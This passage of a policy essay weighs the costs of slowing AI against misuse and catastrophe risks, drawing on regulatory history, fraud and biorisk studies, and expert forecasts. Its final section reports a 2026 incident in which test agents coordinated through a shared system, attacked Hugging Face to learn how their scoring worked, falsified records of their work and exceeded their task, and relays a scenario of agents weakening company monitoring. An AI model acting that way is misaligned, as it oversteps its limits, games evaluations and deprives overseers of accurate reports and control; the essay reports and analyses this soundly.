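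Congress passed the law because of thalidomide, a sedative that doctors also prescribed for morning sickness. Companies sold it in 46 countries, and it caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 children (Vargesson, 2015, *Thalidomide‐induced teratogenesis*). It never went on sale in the United States because Frances Kelsey, a physician at the FDA, doubted its safety and used the old law to withhold approval despite industry pressure. Her decision is strong evidence for checking that drugs are safe, but it provides little evidence about whether companies should also have to prove that their drugs work.

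Charles Hooper and David Henderson, quoted in Econlib's *Two Thalidomide Disasters*, argue that the 1962 law led to more deaths than thalidomide did. That could easily be true. If each of the 10,000 children had lost 70 years of healthy life, which overstates the harm to those who survived, the total would be 700,000 years. Over six decades, the drugs that the law kept from patients would have had to save only about 12,000 years of life annually to outweigh that loss. But the law also gave the FDA control over experiments on people, and companies began testing drugs on several species. A fair comparison would include the later disasters that these changes prevented, which nobody can count.

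### Reviewing drugs faster

For years after 1962, Americans waited longer than the British for many new drugs. Between 1962 and early 1979, three to four times as many drugs in nine fields of medicine became available only in Britain as became available only in the United States, according to the Cato Institute's *Rx More Regulation or Better Therapies*.

In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees to pay for more reviewers, and in return the agency accepted deadlines. Approval times fell from 24.2 months in 1991 to 14.2 in 2002. *Assessing the Impacts of the Prescription Drug User Fee Acts* (Berndt, Gottschalk and colleagues) attributes about two-thirds of that fall to the new system. The gap with other countries later reversed. Friends of Cancer Research's *20 Years of FDA Leadership in Novel Cancer Drug Approvals* (2025) reports that 71 of 73 new cancer drugs in 2003–16 reached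 American patients first. The FDA saved time while still requiring companies to prove that their drugs worked, as it had since 1962.

Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2005), in *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA*, estimated that faster access to drugs was worth 180,000 to 310,000 years of life, while drugs that companies later withdrew for safety reasons caused the loss of at most 56,000. They converted the gain from the drugs' economic value rather than counting patients who lived longer. The loss excludes any harm from drugs that stayed on the market.

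Deadlines also had a drawback. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found that drugs approved right before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later, as Harvard News Office (2008) reported. KFF Health News' *Nearly 1 In 3 Recent FDA Drug Approvals* describes a different study, which found fewer safety problems among drugs that the FDA approved in under 200 days. The two findings are compatible because reviewers can approve a drug quickly when the evidence for it is clear, but a deadline may lead them to approve a doubtful one.

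Waiting for a treatment to be approved has risks, because sick people look for something else to take. In *Peltzman Revisited*, Mulligan (2021) argues that studies of FDA rules are incomplete if they ignore the unregulated and possibly dangerous treatments people use before an approved one is available. He also finds that faster approval of Covid vaccines in 2020 had unprecedented net benefits.

### Nuclear power

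Substitution did even more harm in electricity. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany shut down more than half of its nuclear capacity. In *The private and external costs of Germany's nuclear phase-out*, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha used hourly data on power plants and machine learning to estimate which plants would otherwise have run. They found that coal and imported electricity replaced most of the lost power. The phase-out cost society €3–8 billion a year, mostly from deaths caused by air pollution.

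An earlier version of the study estimated that Germany's nuclear phaseout caused about 1,100 extra deaths a year, according to the Washington Examiner's *German nuclear phaseout is causing 1,100 additional deaths a year*. For the phaseout to prevent as many deaths as that, the reactors, if left open, would have had to cause an accident that killed 11,000 people every ten years on average. The best-known United Nations projection for Chernobyl, the worst reactor accident in history, is up to 4,000 deaths among the people most exposed, though some estimates for the whole of Europe are several times higher.

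The cost in euros depends on the value placed on each life, and the yearly loss shrinks as Germany closes its coal plants. Germany could have avoided many of the deaths by closing coal plants before nuclear ones. Even so, the nuclear phase-out is one of the clearest cases of a restriction that killed more people than it was likely to save.

A worldwide estimate is far less reliable. Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024) calculate in *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power* that the slowdown in building reactors after Chernobyl led to the loss of 318 million years of life. They assume that nuclear power would have kept growing at its earlier rate, which would have added 389 plants, each saving over 800,000 years of life by reducing pollution (Reason, *Nuclear Energy Prevents Air Pollution and Saves Lives*). But the United States accounts for 141 million of the lost years, and American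 utilities had stopped ordering reactors by the end of the 1970s, several years before Chernobyl.

The estimated saving per plant also looks much too high. At that rate, 104 plants would save more than two million years of life annually, equivalent to preventing about 200,000 deaths if each victim lost ten years. Yet a National Research Council study, cited in Scientific American's *Chernobyl Didn't Kill Nuclear Power*, found that replacing all 104 American reactors with coal plants in 2005 would have caused thousands of extra deaths a year. Makarin and colleagues warn against taking their total literally, and they couldn't quantify the accidents avoided.

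After Chernobyl, donations from fossil fuel companies to members of Congress became strongly associated with votes against nuclear power, so opposition came from competitors as well as frightened voters. The lack of new reactors also kept older ones, which had more accidents, running past their planned retirement.

### Golden rice

Scientists engineered golden rice to contain beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Vitamin A deficiency blinds and kills many young children in poor countries. Researchers announced the rice in 2000, but no country approved it for commercial growing until the Philippines did in 2021. A Philippine court stopped cultivation in 2024.

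Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman estimated in *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition* (2014) that India had lost about 1.4 million years of healthy life because of a decade's delay in introducing Golden Rice. They combined estimates of the harm from vitamin A deficiency with assumptions about how many people would eat the rice, and assumed that farmers could have started growing it in the early 2000s.

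That starting date is the weakest part of the estimate. The first version contained little beta-carotene, and a version with up to 23 times as much appeared only in 2005. In field trials reported in 2014, the rice yielded less than local varieties, and breeders had to switch to a different genetic line. *Disembedding grain* (Glenn Stone and Dominic Glover, 2016) argues that problems with the plants delayed the project more than activists did. Ingo Potrykus, one of the rice's inventors, blames regulation for about ten years of delay. Both explanations may be partly right, because expensive approval rules discourage breeders from developing several lines at once, which makes a bad choice of line harder to correct.

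### Self-driving cars

Developers of driverless cars still have much to learn when the cars first go on sale. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the research organisation RAND asked whether regulators should allow such cars once they are 10% safer than the average human driver or wait until they are 75% or 90% safer.

Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save thousands of lives over 15 years and possibly hundreds of thousands over 30, according to Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save "hundreds of thousands" of lives*. Earlier introduction saved more lives in nearly all of the modeled scenarios in the short term and in all of them in the long term. Crashes on American roads killed 35,200 people in 2015, so making all driving 10% safer would save about 3,500 lives a year. The larger gain comes from the modeled cars improving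 as they drive more miles.

The result depends on the public tolerating crashes in the meantime. In October 2023 a driverless taxi from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street after another car had hit her. California suspended Cruise's permits, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis the following year. Early deployment can therefore set a developer back, though Waymo, Google's sister company, kept operating in the same city.

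Waymo's cars are now far safer than the 10% standard. A study by its own researchers, covering 56.7 million driverless miles up to January 2025, found 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had. That is too few miles to measure the effect on deaths, because Americans drive about 80 million miles for every road death. If the same reduction applied to deaths on all American roads, it would save about 30,000 lives a year.

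In *Regulating AI*, Furman uses earlier Waymo data to argue that regulators should compare AI with humans rather than with perfection. The data support him, but they don't show what would have happened under RAND's lenient rule. Waymo began with safety drivers in a few places and expanded gradually under permits, so its record is better evidence for staged release than for a low entry standard.

### Leaded petrol

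Petrol companies began adding lead to fuel in 1923 because it made engines run more smoothly. The next year, several workers at an American refinery died of lead poisoning, and in 1925 the additive's manufacturer suspended sales while a government committee investigated.

The pause in leaded petrol sales for safety research failed. The committee spent about seven months studying some 250 men, most of them drivers and garage workers. It found no good reason for a ban, but warned that longer exposure might be harmful and recommended further research. Sales resumed in 1926, and for the next four decades the industry paid for most of the research. The United States began to phase out leaded petrol only in the 1970s, and Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021.

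In *Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood* (2022), Michael McFarland, Matt Hauer and Aaron Reuben estimated that lead had lowered the IQ of Americans alive in 2015 by a total of 824 million points, or about 2.6 each. They combined blood tests with records of petrol use and applied a known relationship between lead in children's blood and IQ. Paint and water pipes also expose children to lead, so petrol may account for somewhat less than the full loss, though even half of it would be 412 million points.

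A ban on leaded petrol in 1925 would have sacrificed little, because engineers already knew that alcohol could do the same job as lead. In the formula, *B* was small and *H* was huge, so even a modest suspicion of harm should have been enough to justify a ban.

### Privacy law and Italy's ChatGPT ban

The European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, which took effect in 2018, gives more direct evidence about software. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Rebecca Janssen and colleagues studied 4.1 million apps in Google's store and found that about a third of existing apps left and launches of new ones fell by half.

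Most of the apps that left had few users, so the fall in launches mattered more. Nobody can tell in advance which apps will succeed, so a store with half as many new apps gets fewer unexpected successes. Janssen and colleagues modeled this process and estimated that users would eventually lose about a third of the value they got from apps. They did not count the value of better privacy, which was the purpose of the law.

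Furman says that Europe's more extensive AI rules have slowed progress there. He cites a study of how the GDPR affected investment in technology companies, published in 2019, five years before the EU adopted its AI Act. The study is reasonable evidence that digital rules can discourage investors, but it didn't examine any AI rules.

At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, partly because ChatGPT didn't check users' ages. OpenAI blocked the service in Italy for about four weeks.

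David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky studied Italy's ChatGPT ban by comparing Italian programmers on GitHub, a site for sharing code, with programmers elsewhere in Europe. Their first study, of about 8,000 users, found that Italians' output fell by around half for two working days and then recovered, while more people looked for ways around the ban. Their later study, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), covered more than 36,000 users. It found that experienced programmers got less routine work done during the ban, while inexperienced ones briefly produced more and better code.

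Investors reacted more strongly. *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu et al., 2023) found that shares in the Italian companies most exposed to generative AI did about 9% worse than shares in less exposed ones. A month without ChatGPT could hardly reduce a company's long-run value that much, so investors may have feared a longer ban or stricter rules, or something else may have hurt the same companies. The ban shows that people quickly evade a local block on a popular tool, but it was too short to show how much harm a lasting restriction would do.

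### What carries over to AI

Most of these studies measure only what people lost. Peltzman's paper leaves out drug safety, Janssen and colleagues leave out privacy, and Makarin and colleagues leave out avoided meltdowns. These studies show that restrictions cause losses, but not that the losses outweigh the benefits. The two studies that best weigh both sides, on faster drug review and Germany's reactors, find that the restriction did more harm than good. Their results are fairly strong support for the modest claim that rules on particular uses of AI can do the same.

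Mulligan's point about substitutes applies to medical chatbots. If a rule delays an approved one, some patients will ask a general chatbot that nobody has tested for medical use, and others will get no advice at all. Under Furman's proposal, regulators would count such losses along with other risks of slower AI, such as cancer deaths from delayed drugs. He would leave this to existing agencies, which already know the alternatives in their fields.

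In an interview also called *Regulating AI* (Pethokoukis and Howell, 2024), Bronwyn Howell, who studies technology regulation, argues that AI is harder to regulate than a medicine. A drug company knows who will take its product and roughly which harms to look for, but AI models can have abilities that their developers didn't expect, and other companies can build on them in ways the developers don't control. She concludes that early rules may block good uses and create a false sense of security. Her argument also weakens the case for relying on courts and recalls, because people who don't know what harm to look for may notice it late.

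How late depends on the technology, as this table shows.

| Technology | When people recognised the harm | What stopping it achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Thalidomide | About four years after launch | New cases ended, but the injuries were permanent |
| Leaded petrol | About fifty years after launch | Exposure fell, but adults did not regain lost IQ |
| Driverless cars | At once, after each crash | A company can ground its fleet the same day |
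| AI that escapes human control | Possibly too late to respond | Possibly nothing |

Most uses of AI in hospitals, offices and cars resemble driverless taxis. People can observe the errors, compare them with human errors and withdraw the product, which keeps *H* small. A tool that slowly made doctors worse at their jobs would be more like leaded petrol, and regulators would need to track its effects for years to detect the harm.

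Drugs, reactors and apps could not have caused human extinction, so their history cannot show how much launching AI earlier would add to that risk. The amount matters because, if AI would prevent 15% of deaths, launching it a year earlier is worthwhile only if that adds less than about 0.11 percentage points to the chance of extinction. The history is also a biased sample, since people can study only the technologies they survived.

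These cases also offer a little evidence about how a frontier pause might end. Italy lifted its ban once OpenAI had met a short list of demands, including clearer privacy information and an age check. Sales of leaded petrol resumed because a short study of the wrong people found too little evidence of harm. Germany's nuclear moratorium, which Barnett cites, became a phase-out even though the country's reactors had not become more dangerous. A pause is therefore more likely to end on time, and for a good reason, if governments decide at the start which tests a developer must pass and check that those tests can detect the feared harm.

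## How large the harms of misuse are

People have had generative AI to misuse for only a few years, whereas drugs and reactors have decades of accident records. Crime reports show some of the harm so far, but they rarely show whether a crime would have happened without AI. The evidence on engineered pandemics comes from experiments and forecasts.

### Fraud

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center counted AI-related complaints separately for the first time in 2025. Its *2025 IC3 Report* (2026) lists 22,364 of them, with losses of $893 million. Fake investments accounted for $632 million of those losses, according to SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026).

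| Type of crime | All reported losses, 2025 | AI-related losses | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | $8.6 billion | $632 million | 7% |
| Fake emails from a boss or supplier | $3.0 billion | $30 million | 1% |
| Romance scams | $929 million | $19 million | 2% |
| All internet crime | $20.9 billion | $893 million | 4% |

The FBI acknowledges that many victims don't realize that AI was used, according to PPC Land. Many others never report the crime. beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) reports that the Consumer Federation of America scaled up the FBI's figures to allow for this and estimated that AI-enabled fraud cost Americans $6.3 billion. That is about seven times the FBI's number, the same multiple as for online crime in general. The Federation therefore seems to have assumed that victims of AI fraud are as unlikely to report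 it as victims of other online crime.

It is harder to tell how much of this fraud AI added. The FBI's label covers crimes that couldn't have been committed without AI as well as those where the criminal only used a chatbot to tidy up an email. Total reported losses rose by about $4.3 billion between 2024 and 2025. Even if AI caused all of the $893 million, that would explain only about a fifth of the rise.

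AI use that nobody noticed may account for more of the losses. Losses to phishing (messages that trick people into handing over passwords or money) tripled in 2025 while the number of complaints fell slightly, as one would expect if the messages had become more convincing. But phishing losses had nearly quadrupled the year before, and the figures don't show how much of the increase was due to AI.

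Even the higher estimate, $6.3 billion, is small compared with what people gain from the same tools. Brynjolfsson and colleagues valued Americans' use of generative AI at $183 billion a year beyond what they pay, about 29 times as much. This comparison somewhat understates the harm, because the losses fall on far fewer people. The average AI-related complaint was for about $40,000, and one person losing that much at once does more harm than 40,000 people losing a dollar each. In 2025 the FBI warned 3,780 victims of cryptocurrency investment fraud and referred 38 of them to a specialist for suicide intervention.

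### Cyberattacks and sexual abuse

In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) drew on more than 100 million posts from cybercrime forums and chat channels. They found little evidence that AI had made hacking easier for beginners, who got more use from ready-made scripts. Skilled criminals mostly used ordinary commercial models for routine programming. AI mainly affected schemes that criminals had already automated, such as social media bots, manipulated search results and some romance scams.

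Their study leaves out state hackers and organised crime groups, and it appeared in March 2026, before that year's strongest models came out. It also called scenarios in which AI breaks out and seizes infrastructure "effectively science fiction", four months before AI agents attacked Hugging Face.

A randomised trial for the UK AI Security Institute also found little effect. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, asked 157 people to attempt a series of simulated attacks, half of them with AI. Almost no one finished the harder attacks. On the easiest one, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among technical participants, but the results were generally too uncertain to rule out chance. The trial ended in January 2026, and its models, such as GPT-5 and Claude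 Opus 4.1, are now well behind the frontier.

More recent reports are gloomier. Coker (2026), in *Microsoft*, reports the company's warning that attackers have gained the advantage over defenders by using AI to work faster and on a larger scale. Once inside a network, they can now do in minutes what used to take much longer. Microsoft's yearly *Digital Defense Report* (2026) says that AI is also speeding up defence. The company sees a great many attacks, but it also sells protection against them.

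Faster attacks don't always do more damage. Reported losses to ransomware, which locks victims' files until they pay, fell from $60 million in 2023 to $12 million in 2024, then rose to $32 million in 2025. The FBI cautions that these figures usually leave out lost business and repairs, so the true cost is higher.

The trend is clearer for AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. Pandey (2026) reports in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* that the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes child sexual abuse material, identified 6,310 AI-generated images in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025. If the second half is similar, the yearly number will nearly triple. The count depends partly on how hard analysts look, but AI clearly adds some harm, because nobody could have made these images without it.

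Money is a very poor measure of this kind of harm. The FBI received 355 AI-related complaints from people aged 17 or younger in 2025, with average losses of about $360. Measured in dollars, those cases would look trivial, whatever the children went through.

Some of this abuse requires no skill. Hughes and colleagues describe how, in early 2026, people used the image generator in Musk's Grok to make sexualised pictures of real people without their consent. The product had very few restrictions on this. A company can prevent much of that harm by changing the product, and other users would lose very little.

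### A laboratory trial with novices

The harm from misuse would be far greater if AI helped someone start a pandemic. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks that model the work of producing a virus (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). Half could use only the internet, while the rest could also use the leading AI models of mid-2025, without the usual safety filters.

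Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group succeeded more often at growing cells (69% compared with 55%) and got further through almost every stage of the work. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimate that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

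So few people finished that the trial could have missed a large effect. Hong and colleagues had expected success rates of 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rate they saw without AI, a trial of this size would have a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The trial is good evidence that chatbots in mid-2025 didn't turn beginners into competent virologists, but weak evidence that they gave no help.

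Later models may help more. The models in the trial often gave wrong answers on one of the core tasks, and newer tools that specialise in biology make fewer such errors. People may also get better at using AI. In the trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph for a model to examine, and participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Trained biologists, who can recognise a bad answer, might gain more than novices did. But the trial supplied a working laboratory and the materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain.

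### Forecasts of a human-caused epidemic

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters how likely people were to cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert said 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI gained certain abilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting (*Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*).

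Hong and colleagues point out that leading models already outperform experts on tests of this kind, so at least part of the experts' condition seems to have been met. But the trial showed that a model can do very well on tests and still give novices little practical help.

In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people a similar question before the trial's results were known. Thirty were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, and the rest were experts in biosecurity or virology. The question covered any outbreak, whether from an accident or an attack, that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage.

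The median forecast was again 0.3%. The respondents had expected 27% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. After learning that only 5% had, they lowered their median forecast to 0.2%. They said they would raise it to 0.7% if a new trial found success rates of 25% with AI and 5% without.

The answers behind these medians varied widely. In the first round, the middle half ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. AI also adds only part of the estimated risk, because people could cause an epidemic without it. In the 2025 survey, AI added 1.2 percentage points. In the later one, a fivefold improvement in novices' success would add about 0.4 points.

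Developers classify their own models too, but their classifications don't give a probability. Anthropic has a lower threshold for help with known types of chemical and biological weapons and a higher one for help with new types. In its September 2026 system card, Anthropic treats Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached the lower threshold. In November it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher one. Mowshowitz agreed, but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

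### From a probability to deaths per year

Suppose that AI adds one percentage point a year to the chance of a pandemic that kills 10 million people. That death toll is lower than the roughly 15 million extra deaths that the World Health Organization estimates for the first two years of Covid-19. The expected loss is 1% of 10 million, or 100,000 deaths a year, about 0.16% of the 62 million deaths that happen each year anyway. The table shows the expected loss for other probabilities and death tolls.

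| Added chance per year | Event kills 10 million | Event kills 100 million | Event kills 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 points | 1,000 (0.0016%) | 10,000 (0.016%) | 100,000 (0.16%) |
| 0.1 points | 10,000 (0.016%) | 100,000 (0.16%) | 1 million (1.6%) |
| 1 point | 100,000 (0.16%) | 1 million (1.6%) | 10 million (16%) |
| 5 points | 500,000 (0.8%) | 5 million (8%) | 50 million (81%) |

The percentages can be compared directly with *a*, the share of deaths that AI in full use would prevent. If a one-year delay postpones everything AI does, people go without one year of prevented deaths and avoid one year of added risk, so the delay saves lives on balance if the percentage in the table is higher than *a*. Plausible values of *a* run from about 1% to 45%, with 15% in the middle.

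At *a* = 15%, misuse outweighs the medical gains only if AI raises the yearly chance of an event that kills a billion people by at least about one percentage point. At *a* = 1%, the same increase in the chance of an event that kills 100 million is enough. An event that kills 10 million doesn't outweigh even a 1% medical gain at any probability in the table. Counting years of life lost instead of deaths could make the estimated harm of the pandemic up to four times as large.

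The harm from ordinary misuse is well below these amounts. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a panel of experts forecast in May and June 2026 that cybercrime losses reported to the FBI would reach $70 billion in 2031 if AI progress was rapid and $46 billion if it was slow. At $10 million per life, the $24 billion difference is equivalent to 2,400 deaths, or about 17,000 if multiplied by seven to account for unreported crime. About 3.1 million Americans die each year, so AI would offset that loss by preventing 0.5% of those deaths.

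The same experts gave a 62% chance that a single AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050. On this scale, $100 billion equals 10,000 deaths, or 0.016% of the deaths worldwide in one year.

### How much depends on the largest events

The epidemic forecasts can't go directly in the table because they cover every outbreak above 100,000 deaths, and most of those would probably kill far fewer than 10 million people. The expected number of deaths depends on how quickly the probability of an outbreak falls as its death toll rises.

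How many deaths to expect from the 1.2 points that AI added in the 2025 survey depends on how much less likely deadlier outbreaks are. If an outbreak at least ten times as deadly is one-tenth as likely, AI adds about 15,000 deaths a year on average, or 0.02% of all deaths. If it is one-third as likely, AI adds about 850,000, or 1.4%, and about 95% of those deaths come from outbreaks that kill more than 100 million people. These two assumptions are illustrations, and the survey doesn't show which is closer to the truth. Both are consistent with the experts' 1.5% forecast, so two people could accept it and still disagree more than fiftyfold about how many deaths to expect.

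The median expert on the 2026 panel put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2050 at 5% if AI progress is rapid by 2030 and 1% if it is slow. If such a catastrophe killed 830 million people, the four-point difference would come to about 1.4 million expected deaths a year, or 2.2% of all deaths. That is more than AI would prevent at *a* = 1% but much less than it would prevent at *a* = 15%. The forecast includes loss of control as well as misuse, so the part due to misuse is smaller.

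### Whether slower AI means less misuse

Each year of delay may prevent less than a year's worth of misuse, because the models fraudsters already have can write a convincing message or clone a voice. Even with slow AI progress, the panel expected reported cybercrime losses to rise from $21 billion to $46 billion by 2031, about half the rise it expected with rapid progress. The slow scenario also assumes that AI remains no more than a capable assistant until 2030, which would take far more than a brief pause.

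A limit on frontier training could do more to prevent biological attacks if current models can't give an attacker serious help but later ones can. But if the delay also holds back vaccines and other defences, the period when attackers have that help and the defences aren't ready will be just as long.

Withholding a finished model may hold back defenders more than attackers. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, models a developer that has a dangerous but useful system and must decide whether to release its weights, the numbers that let anyone run a copy. If the developer withholds them, a well-funded attacker may steal the model, imitate it or use a foreign equivalent, while a volunteer who maintains security software usually can't.

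In the model, each group finds a substitute at a constant rate λ. The share of the group that has one after *t* years is

1 − e<sup>−λ*t*</sup>

The remaining share, e<sup>−λ*t*</sup>, has access at that point only if the developer releases the model. Commey's illustrative rates give the following results after one year.

| Group | Average time to find a substitute | Have one after a year | Would gain access from release |
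|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated attackers | 1.05 years | 61% | 39% |
| Defenders | 1.43 years | 50% | 50% |
| Casual attackers | Very long | Almost none | Almost all |

Releasing a model helps defenders more than sophisticated attackers if the model is equally useful to both. It also gives casual attackers nearly everything they lacked. Commey therefore concludes that attackers' ability to switch to substitutes faster doesn't by itself justify release.

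The paper compares four policies: keeping the model under the developer's control, giving selected defenders early access before a public release, releasing it with safeguards, and releasing it with few restrictions. On Commey's baseline assumptions, the best policy is giving defenders 1.72 years of early access, narrowly ahead of immediate release with safeguards. Across 2,048 combinations of assumptions, release with safeguards is best in 44%, early access for defenders in 31%, developer control in 18% and release with few restrictions in 7%. These percentages aren't probabilities, and they depend on the range of assumptions tested. Developer control is best in 32% of cases when Commey widens the range, and in only 8% when he narrows it.

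Early access helps only if defenders put protection in place before the public release and before attackers find a substitute. If defenders need about five months on average, a three-month head start gives them a 42% chance of finishing in time, and a head start of 1.72 years gives them a 72% chance. If they need two years on average, as they might for a vaccine, the chance can't exceed 34%, however long the head start is.

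The model therefore supports wider access more strongly for cybersecurity, where defenders can sometimes fix a flaw within days, than for biology. The harm from a catastrophe is an input to the model, so the model can't be used to estimate it. If the assumed irreversible loss from release is large enough, control is the best policy no matter how much the defenders lose.

### Safeguards or a general slowdown

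Some of the most effective measures against misuse don't restrict AI. In 2025 the FBI and banks froze $679 million of the $1.16 billion that criminals had tried to steal in 3,900 cases, without delaying any cures. The frozen amount equals about three-quarters of all reported AI-related losses.

Safeguards on the models also help somewhat. Half of the AI users in the trial by Aguirre and colleagues had at least one request refused, and 40% of those needed three or more further attempts. Hughes and colleagues found encouraging evidence that safeguards limit new kinds of crime. Neither study provides evidence that refusals would stop a determined expert.

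The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that experts expected a combination of measures to bring the risk of epidemics back close to its original level. Developers would keep their models' weights private and add safeguards, and companies that make DNA would screen orders for dangerous sequences.

Suppose these measures remove nine-tenths of the 1.2 points that AI adds. They also block some legitimate research, as Anthropic's filter on Fable 5 did. The next table compares one year of such safeguards with a one-year delay to all of AI's effects, at *a* = 15%.

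| Measure | Deaths from blocked or delayed treatment | Deaths prevented if the epidemic kills 10 million | Deaths prevented if it kills 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards that block 0.1% of medical gains | 9,300 | 108,000 | 10.8 million |
| Safeguards that block 1% of medical gains | 93,000 | 108,000 | 10.8 million |
| One-year delay | 9.3 million | 120,000 | 12 million |

If the epidemic would kill 10 million people, the delay causes far more deaths than it prevents. Safeguards are worthwhile, but only barely if they block 1% of the medical gains, so it matters a lot whether a filter blocks cancer researchers.

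If the epidemic would kill a billion people, the delay is also worthwhile without safeguards. But if safeguards have already removed 90% of the risk, the delay would prevent only 1.2 million further deaths while causing 9.3 million. The delay is worthwhile only if the safeguards leave more than about 78% of the risk.

If someone steals a model or releases its weights, users can remove its safeguards. Screening DNA orders would still work against many of those users, since it doesn't depend on which model they have. It wouldn't stop an attacker who makes DNA without ordering it, or an AI system that causes harm without anyone asking it to.

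## How much safety a delay buys

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, although nobody had asked them to. The attack is the best-documented case so far of AI systems escaping their developer's control. A slowdown is worth the welfare it sacrifices only if people use the extra time to make larger incidents less likely.

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents to test how well its models could exploit software flaws, and it meant to keep each agent isolated from the others. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that the company had reduced the models' safeguards to test their full abilities.

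METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what happened between 7 and 13 July. Mistakes in the test made some tasks impossible. Agents stuck on those tasks looked for ways to cheat and discovered they could leave messages for one another in a shared system. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

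The agents could already produce the right answers. They wrongly believed that the scoring program would also check how they had found the answers, so they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. They also looked for ways to falsify the records of their work, and about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contain small falsified entries. Agents joined the attack even after recognising that it went beyond their task.

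METR took no payment for the investigation, but it had limited time and access. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and relied on AI tools to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. METR says these tools are often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove confidential details from the report.

The incident shows that hundreds of agents can work together for days against their developer's wishes and tamper with the records people would use to catch them. The agents were trying to pass a test, and the incident doesn't show them seeking power or trying to hurt anyone.

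Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, was more alarmed. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), she writes that, compared with the cheating seen six months earlier, the attack feels more than halfway to a full AI takeover. She expects that within about six months, agents will be able to run a hidden operation inside an AI company. They could then draw newer models into it, weaken the company's monitoring and gradually take over its research. She also notes that these agents made little effort to hide from people, so the next group might give less warning.

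"Halfway" is her judgment of how far the agents' behaviour has changed. A takeover would also require every later step to succeed while people tried to stop it. One reader suggested a simpler explanation, that the agents were trying very hard to complete a task and secrecy and cooperation happened to help. This may well be right, but a more capable system trying equally hard could do far more damage.

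### Estimates of the risk

A single incident is weak evidence about the chance of extinction, so people who want a number usually turn to surveys. In the largest survey of AI researchers, which Katja Grace and colleagues ran in late 2023, the median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The 2,778 respondents, about 15% of those invited, had published at leading AI conferences or in leading journals.

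Another group in the same survey was asked only about cases where people fail to control AI, and their median estimate was 10%. The risk from one cause can't be higher than the risk from all causes, for which the median estimate was 5%, so the wording of the question probably affected the answers. People with strong views may also have been more likely to respond.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, experts and superforecasters made forecasts alone, then spent months exchanging arguments in teams. The median expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. The discussions barely narrowed the gap.

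*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) cites two much higher estimates. Samotsvety, a small group of forecasters, put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI at 25% by 2100. The AI Futures Project uses 75% in a worked example of AI development at full speed.

The last two columns of the table show how much of each risk a one-year delay would have to remove to break even. These figures assume that every event kills everyone, which overstates the harm from a takeover that people survive.

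| Estimate | Event | Chance | Share to remove at *a* = 1 | Share to remove at *a* = 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | More than all of it | 30% |
| Tournament experts, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 3% | 25% | 4% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or severe loss of power | 5% | 15% | 2% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | The same, through failure to control AI | 10% | 8% | 1% |
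| Samotsvety, 2022 | Takeover by 2100 | 25% | 3% | 0.5% |
| AI Futures Project, 2026 | Loss of control during rapid progress | 75% | 1% | 0.2% |

All but the last estimate are several years old, and respondents hadn't seen AI agents like those of 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel is more recent, but its forecasts also cover catastrophes well short of extinction.

### What researchers can do with the time

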